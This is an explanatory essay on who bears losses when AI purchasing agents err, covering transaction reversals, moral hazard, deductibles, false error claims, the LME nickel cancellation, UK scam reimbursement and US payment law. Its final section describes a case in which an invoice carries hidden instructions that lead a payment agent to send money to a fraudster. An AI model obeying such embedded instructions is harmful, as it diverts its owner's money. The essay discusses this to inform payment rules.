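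On 20 July, most of them adopted a new version of the software. It moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen money, into a contract from which the fund's investors could claim refunds. It did not return the ledger to its June state, so five weeks of unrelated transactions survived. A minority thought the change broke the promise of irreversibility and kept running the old version, which continues as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. A hub's members could split similarly if a reversal seemed illegitimate, but they would first have to build or find another hub.

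The delay in the fund's code made this reversal much easier, since the attacker could not spend the ether or sell it to people who knew nothing of the theft. In a 2025 case, the attacker was able to move part of the money out. On 22 May, the attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, froze about $160 million by rejecting any transaction from the attacker's accounts, but the attacker had already moved around $60 million to Ethereum.

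A week later, validators and other holders representing about 91% of the voting power approved a software change that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature. The change could not move the money on Ethereum, because the window for reversing that part had closed when the money left Sui.

A hub that runs its own ledger could make such a change within minutes, without a vote. If it keeps that power, it should warn members in its terms that even a final balance could change in an emergency. To make its promise of finality more convincing, it can let members withdraw their money to an outside bank as soon as the window closes.

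## Deciding who bears the loss, and keeping participants careful

When a hub reverses the valve order, the manufacturer gets its $12,000 back, but somebody still has to pay for the courier, the restocking and any valve the supplier can't resell. The choice of who pays affects how many mistakes happen. Owners who expect the hub to undo errors may check their agents less. A buyer may call a purchase a mistake because it has found a better price. The hub may supervise its members less closely if it can cancel the trades that would expose its neglect. All three are forms of moral hazard, but a rule that makes owners more careful doesn't make the hub supervise more closely.

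### When the owner stops checking

Suppose 3% of an agent's purchases go wrong and each error costs $200. For $2 per purchase, the owner can run a check that cuts the error rate to 1%. The expected loss per purchase falls from $6 to $2, so the check saves $4 and is worth its price.

If the hub covers 80% of every loss, the owner bears only $40 of each error. The check now saves the owner $0.80 and still costs $2, so the owner drops it. Errors again cost $6 per purchase, of which the hub pays $4.80.

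| Owner's share of the loss | Owner's cost with the check | Owner's cost without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 | $6.00 | Keeps the check |
| 60% | $3.20 | $3.60 | Keeps the check |
| 50% | $3.00 | $3.00 | No difference |
| 20% | $2.40 | $1.20 | Drops the check |
| 0% | $2.00 | $0.00 | Drops the check |

The owner has to bear at least half the loss for the check to pay for itself. More generally, if a check costs c and lowers the chance of an error by d, and an error costs L, the owner's share must be at least c ÷ (d × L). For a $12,000 error, the owner would need to bear only 0.8% of the loss to justify the same $2 check. For a $20 error, the check would not be worth running even without a hub, because it would save only $0.40.

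Owners also have reasons to be careful even when they can get a refund. If the manufacturer's machine stands idle for three days because the valves don't fit, the hub is unlikely to pay for the lost production. But bearing the whole loss does not guarantee care. In 2012, Knight Capital ran faulty trading software on live markets, even though it had to bear the losses itself.

### Deductibles, fees and reliability

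The original rollback proposal for AI agents suggested borrowing terms from insurance. A deductible is a fixed amount that the owner pays towards each loss before the cover starts. In the example, the check makes an error two percentage points less likely, so with a $100 deductible the check is worth $2 to the owner, whether the error is for $200 or $12,000.

A fixed deductible is too small to encourage expensive checks. Suppose an engineer's review costs $60 and makes a $12,000 error one percentage point less likely. The review prevents $120 of losses on average, but an owner with a $100 deductible would pay $60 to save $1. The owner would have to bear at least $6,000 of the loss for the review to be worthwhile. A co-payment, a percentage of each loss, gives the owner a larger share of large losses. An owner who paid the first $100 and half of the rest would bear $150 of a $200 error and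 $6,050 of a $12,000 one, enough to justify checks against both.

A loss of $6,050 could still ruin a small firm, and small firms need the cover most. The hub could cap the owner's share for small firms and make the engineer's review a condition of cover instead. It would then have to verify that the review took place.

A flat fee does not make owners more careful, because they pay it with or without the check. Suppose the hub charges everyone $4.80 per purchase to fund the 80% cover. An owner without the check pays $6.00 in total, including its share of the errors, and one that adds the check pays $7.20. If every owner ran the check, the hub could cut its fee to $1.60 and each owner would pay only $4.00 in total. To get owners to run the check, the hub has to offer the lower fee only to those that do. The hub can enforce this condition more easily than most insurers could, because it can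 require the check to run on its own systems before it accepts an order, while a car insurer cannot watch its customers drive.

The hub could also limit cover to agents with a good record, which the rollback proposal raised as an open question. However, rare errors take a long time to measure. Suppose careful agents make errors in 1% of purchases and careless ones in 3%, and the hub withdraws cover from any agent with three or more errors in 100 purchases. It would exclude about 8% of the careful agents and keep about 42% of the careless ones. If it instead counted errors over 1,000 purchases and withdrew cover at 20 errors, it would exclude fewer than 1% of the careful agents and keep about 2% of the careless ones. But by then the developer may have updated the model several times, so much of the record would come from earlier versions.

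A reliability test also gives owners a reason to hide errors. If each reversal counts against the agent, an owner may bear the loss from a $50 mistake without reporting it, to stay covered for larger ones, and the hub would lose its earliest warning of a fault. Counting only errors that someone else reports first would reduce this problem.

These terms all act on the owner, who often cannot fix the cause. Suppose a fault in one developer's agent causes 1,000 errors a year, each costing $200, among 10,000 owners. The total loss is $200,000, but each owner loses only $20 on average. If a repair costs $50,000, it pays for itself only if the developer bears at least a quarter of the losses. PYMNTS reported from The Clearing House's conference that a lawyer who works on enforcement in New York argued for going further and making AI providers bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.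 That principle would not cover the valve order if the manufacturer had given its agent the wrong part number. The hub therefore needs a record of both the instructions and the model to bill the right party.

### When a bad deal becomes a "mistake"

A generous reversal rule gives buyers a free option to change their minds. Suppose the manufacturer orders forty correct valves at $300 each, and the hub accepts any claim of error within a week. By the end of that week, the price elsewhere is equally likely to have risen to $330 or fallen to $270. The manufacturer keeps the valves if the price has risen. If it has fallen, the manufacturer falsely claims that its agent made a mistake, returns the valves and buys the same model for $270.

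The option is worth $15 a valve on average, or $600 for the order, and the supplier pays for it. Suppliers that expected such claims would raise their prices, so honest buyers would pay too. A return fee of $30 a valve would remove the profit from lying in this example. It would also charge honest buyers for their mistakes, which would give them a reason to check. Sellers can also misuse a reversal rule, by claiming after a price rise that their agent had quoted too little.

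Some customers do make false claims about card payments. These claims are part of what the card industry calls "friendly fraud", in which a customer keeps the goods and asks the bank to take the money back. Tsosie and Soucy's *When Credit Card Disputes Become ‘Friendly Fraud’* explains that this abuse is costly for retailers. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims made up 4.5% of the money lost to fraud, about twice the share of a year earlier. A bank can lose the money even when it detects a false claim.

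The survey figure is a share of all fraud, so it could have risen partly because other kinds of fraud fell. It also covers card disputes in general, and agent owners may behave differently. They have an unusually believable excuse, since agents are known to make mistakes and the seller never dealt with a person.

The best defence against false claims of error is an instruction that the hub recorded before the purchase. If the record shows that the manufacturer asked for the model its agent bought, the hub can reject the claim without relying on anyone's opinion. If the record is vague, the hub could check whether the owner reports mistakes only when prices fall after a purchase. Such reports are probably false.

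### Letting buyers keep their gains in a crash

Cancellation can also discourage people who do nothing wrong. When prices collapse, a market needs buyers willing to take a risk, and a rule that cancels their trades after prices recover takes away their reward.

Suppose a share that normally costs $100 has fallen to $80. A buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that it will return to $100, for a gain of $20, and a 40% chance that it will fall to $70, for a loss of $10. Buying is worth

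0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = +$8.

Now suppose the exchange cancels 80% of the trades that turn out to be profitable, because a rapid recovery makes the low price look like an error. If the price stays low, the fall looks genuine and the exchange lets the trade stand. The buyer keeps only a fifth of the expected gain and all of the expected loss, so buying is worth

0.2 × 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = −$1.60.

The buyer stays out because 80% of its gains would be cancelled but its losses would stand. If 80% of the losses were cancelled too, the purchase would still have an expected profit of $1.60. This buyer would pay up to $88 for the share with no cancellations, but only about $77 under the lopsided rule. The price therefore has to fall further before anyone buys, and the lower price makes a cancellation more likely.

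A threshold known in advance largely solves this. If the exchange cancels only trades 30% or more below $100, a purchase at $80 is safe and still worth $8. The rule removes the reward for buying at one cent, which is reasonable because nobody means to sell at that price.

Some firms weighed the risk of cancellation during the 2010 flash crash, which is some evidence that traders think this way. Heilbron warns that the threat of cancellation could make firms less willing to use central clearing, which would leave markets harder to trade in and observe. Neither the flash crash nor the fall in nickel trading after March 2022 isolates the effect of cancellation on buyers, so its size remains unclear. A hub could measure it by comparing how many offers to buy remain during sharp price falls before and after it publishes a fixed threshold.

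### The hub's own reasons to be careful

A clearing house puts some of its own money at risk, known as "skin in the game", so that its owners lose money if they admit members that cannot pay. At the end of 2021, LME Clear had $22.75 million at stake. If a member defaulted, LME Clear would first use that member's deposits and default fund contribution, then its own $22.75 million, and only then the other members' contributions. The LME estimated that without the nickel cancellation, LME Clear would have lost the full $22.75 million.

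Cancelling the trades spared the exchange's sister company this loss and passed the cost to traders who had sold at high prices. Heilbron argues that a clearing house that expects such a rescue has less reason to monitor its members. He suggests that rules could either limit when an exchange may cancel trades or allow a mass cancellation only after the clearing house has lost its own stake, and perhaps part of the default fund.

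He argues from incentives and does not measure whether supervision has weakened. His argument also can't explain why the LME failed to see most of Tsingshan's position, because no exchange had cancelled trades on that scale before. After the cancellation, the LME supervised members more closely by requiring them to report their private nickel contracts, though lawsuits and public criticism gave it other reasons to improve. LME Clear's stake was also small, at $22.75 million, or about 2% of the default fund. Its owners probably had more to fear from losing customers than from losing that money.

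The case for cancellation is also strong, and Heilbron himself concludes that it reduced defaults. A rule that made LME Clear lose its stake first would have required at least one default, which might have started the "death spiral" that the clearing house feared.

Each time a hub cancelled trades on a large scale, it could pay a fixed penalty to the participants whose profits it had removed, whether or not anybody had defaulted. If LME Clear had paid out its $22.75 million this way, traders would have received less than two cents for each dollar of the estimated $1.3 billion in profits they lost. The payment would penalize the hub for poor supervision but would compensate traders very little. A larger sum would give the hub a stronger incentive to supervise well, but it might also make the hub hesitate to cancel trades when that was the least harmful choice.

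Heilbron points out that mass cancellation is easier where the clearing house and the exchange belong to the same group. A clearing house that serves unrelated exchanges cannot count on them to cancel trades for its benefit. A hub that both matches agents' orders and guarantees their payments would have a conflict of interest, since it could cancel trades for its own benefit. This strengthens the case for letting an outside panel decide on cancellations.

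### What happened when British banks had to repay scam victims

The United Kingdom offers the best recent evidence on whether people become careless when somebody else covers their losses. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks somebody into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims. This requirement replaced a voluntary code and made the sending and receiving firms share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* (Middleton, Kopra and French) gives the reimbursement limit as £85,000.

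The scheme has some features of insurance. The sending bank may deduct an excess (the British term for a deductible) of up to £100. It can also refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning without good reason. Neither limit applies to a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the scam. The sending and receiving banks split the reimbursement equally. If a customer loses £10,000 and the sending bank deducts the full excess, the customer gets £9,900 back and each bank pays £4,950.

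Before the scheme began, some banks warned that customers would take less care and that the cost would drive payment firms out of the market. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that an independent review found no evidence of either. The regulator used slightly weaker wording, saying it saw no evidence of "significant" moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026).

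In *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), Frontier Economics, the consultancy that carried out the review, concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs in the short term. The main results were as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Losses over Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system | Down about 21%, or £73 million a year |
| Number of scams | Down by about 35,000 |
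| Share of all claims that firms reimbursed | Up from 54% to 65% |
| Share of claims within the scheme that firms reimbursed | 97% |
| Net benefit after firms' extra costs | £17 million to £29 million |

The firms that had previously had the most fraud improved the most, which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) takes as a sign that the incentives work. This is plausible, because the scheme made receiving banks pay half. A receiving bank holds the account the fraudster uses, so it can refuse to open it or freeze it. Before the change, the bank usually paid little when it failed to do so.

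The evidence on how reimbursement affects customers' care is thinner. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that in a PSR survey of more than 1,500 adults, victims whose banks had reimbursed them said they felt more vigilant afterwards. But they may have felt more vigilant without checking payments more carefully, and the scam itself would make most people more cautious whether or not they got their money back. The concern is mainly about customers who have never been victims and assume that the bank will pay.

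The most common scams in the same survey were purchases of less than £200. If the bank applied the full excess, the victim of a £200 scam would bear half the loss, the same share that kept the owner in the earlier example careful, and the victim of a £120 scam would bear most of it. The UK results are therefore weak evidence of how customers would behave if every small loss were fully covered. The excess is trivial for large scams, but few people would knowingly risk £10,000 and a long argument with their bank to save a minute of checking.

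Frontier Economics also cautions that some fraud may have moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Total losses have since risen. APP scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, while losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). This rise is a reason not to treat the first-year reduction as permanent. It does not directly contradict the review, which covers an earlier period and one payment system. Nor does it show that customers have become careless, since criminals may have become more active or more skilful.

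The UK's reassuring result for customers may not carry over to owners of agents. People who fall for a scam feel foolish and lose time even if they recover the money, whereas an owner may hardly notice an agent's mistake once the hub has reversed it. The improvement among firms is a more useful lesson for a hub because it probably does carry over. A marketplace or an agent's developer that has to pay for errors has the same reason to prevent them as a bank does.

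### Who pays under US law

In the United States, the person who set up the agent usually pays for its mistakes. The agent cannot be legally responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, so a person or a company must bear the loss.

Federal law lets consumers dispute "billing errors" on credit cards. These include charges by someone the cardholder had not authorised, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *How to Protect Yourself*. Not receiving what was ordered can also be a billing error, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Neither ground covers an authorised agent that orders the wrong valve. A cardholder also owes what an authorised user spends, as NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?* notes, and banks tend to treat an agent the same way.

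Debit cards and bank transfers come under a different law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, with higher limits for later reports. But under the official commentary on the rules, a consumer who gives somebody a card or password bears the whole loss if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has authority. The regulators were thinking of relatives and colleagues, so it is uncertain whether this exception covers software. A consumer who withdraws an agent's permission is therefore safer telling the bank as well as the agent.

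These laws protect consumers, so the manufacturer would get little help from them. A business normally bears the loss from a transfer if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, also deals with errors in automated contracts. It confirms that two "electronic agents" can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The term covers any program that acts without human review, including software much simpler than today's AI agents. The Act's best-known protection lets an individual escape a contract after making an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. It applies only if the agent gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for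 returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

This would help a shopper who typed 400 instead of 40 on a website with no confirmation page, but not the manufacturer, because its own agent made the error and no individual was dealing with the supplier. Another part of the same section is more useful for a hub. If both parties have agreed to a procedure for detecting errors in transmission and only one follows it, that party can escape a mistake that the other would have caught by following it. A hub could make such a procedure a condition of membership, for example by requiring every supplier's agent to repeat the part number, quantity and thread before accepting an order. A court might still decide that choosing the wrong valve is not an error in transmission, so the hub should put the same remedy in its contract.

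For a consumer's purchase, the likely outcomes are these:

| What went wrong | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the card or the agent | The bank or the seller |
| The seller sends something that the agent did not order | The seller |
| The agent orders the wrong item within its limits | The user, unless the seller accepts a return |
| The agent exceeds its limits | Usually the user, because the bank sees an agent that had permission |
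| The agent pays after the user has told the bank to stop it | Usually the bank |

*AI Agents and the Law* predicted that banks would return the money fairly often when an agent exceeded its authority. The banks' statements in late 2026 suggest otherwise. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase is avoiding the question of responsibility by blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers have given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". That is a fair description for overspending, but it fits less well when an agent makes a wrong purchase within its limits, because the user then has no obvious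 ground for a dispute.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against an agent's incorrect purchases in November 2026. The company combines this protection with its Intent Intelligence Framework, which is meant to verify what the customer wanted before an agent pays. Each transaction has to respect the customer's preferences and limits, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). An insurer that runs this check itself doesn't have to worry that customers will stop checking once they are covered.

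OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which accepts American Express cards, shows the user the final basket and asks them to confirm each purchase before the agent pays (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). This should prevent many errors and makes it easier to say who approved the order. Confirmation works less well for specialised goods. A buyer at the manufacturer who saw "cooling-line valve, 40 units, $12,000" would probably have confirmed it without noticing the thread, and would then have found it harder to argue that the agent was at fault.

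### What sellers can use as evidence

The card networks have no separate type of dispute for agents' mistakes. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* explains that customers use the standard codes, mainly those for fraud, cancelled subscriptions, and goods that are faulty or not as described. Chargeflow sells services for fighting chargebacks, so it has an interest in making them look complicated, but its list fits the legal position. A customer whose agent chose badly has to describe the problem as something else, such as an unauthorised payment. This pushes honest customers towards inaccurate claims and makes it harder for banks to tell them from dishonest ones.

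Chargeflow advises sellers that a customer who sets up an agent has not approved everything the agent buys. For each disputed order, the seller needs to show that the customer gave the agent authority, which basket the customer approved and which agent placed the order. For fraud disputes, Visa also lets a seller point to the customer's earlier undisputed purchases, and since 24 October 2026 those purchases can come from more than one seller. This helps a seller that an agent is using for the first time. The earlier purchases are reasonable evidence that the customer's own agent placed the order, but they don't show whether it bought the right thing.

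Platforms are beginning to collect such records for sellers. When a customer disputes a payment, Shopify, which provides software for online shops, automatically gathers evidence and submits it for the seller. On 25 November 2026 it announced that sellers would get more evidence for disputes over agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Better records should reduce false claims, but they could also leave honest users worse off if the seller can prove that the agent had permission while the user cannot prove what the permission was for. A hub could give both sides the same record.

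### When a fraudster deceives the agent

UK payment rules have a gap where an agent falls for a scam. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a very small business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

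UK law offers two ways to get the money back, and neither clearly applies. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment promptly, but it can argue that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. The reimbursement scheme covers very small businesses, but only for scams in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer. Here the fraudster manipulated only software, and the owner never saw the invoice.

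The result depends on what the owner consented to. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. The rules leave unclear which permission an owner grants by setting up an agent. A hub could require the owner to choose. If the owner allowed payments only to verified accounts, the hub would have to block payments to any other account and would bear the loss if it failed to. If the owner let the agent accept new bank details without asking, the owner would bear more of the loss, because it had turned down the check that would have stopped the payment.
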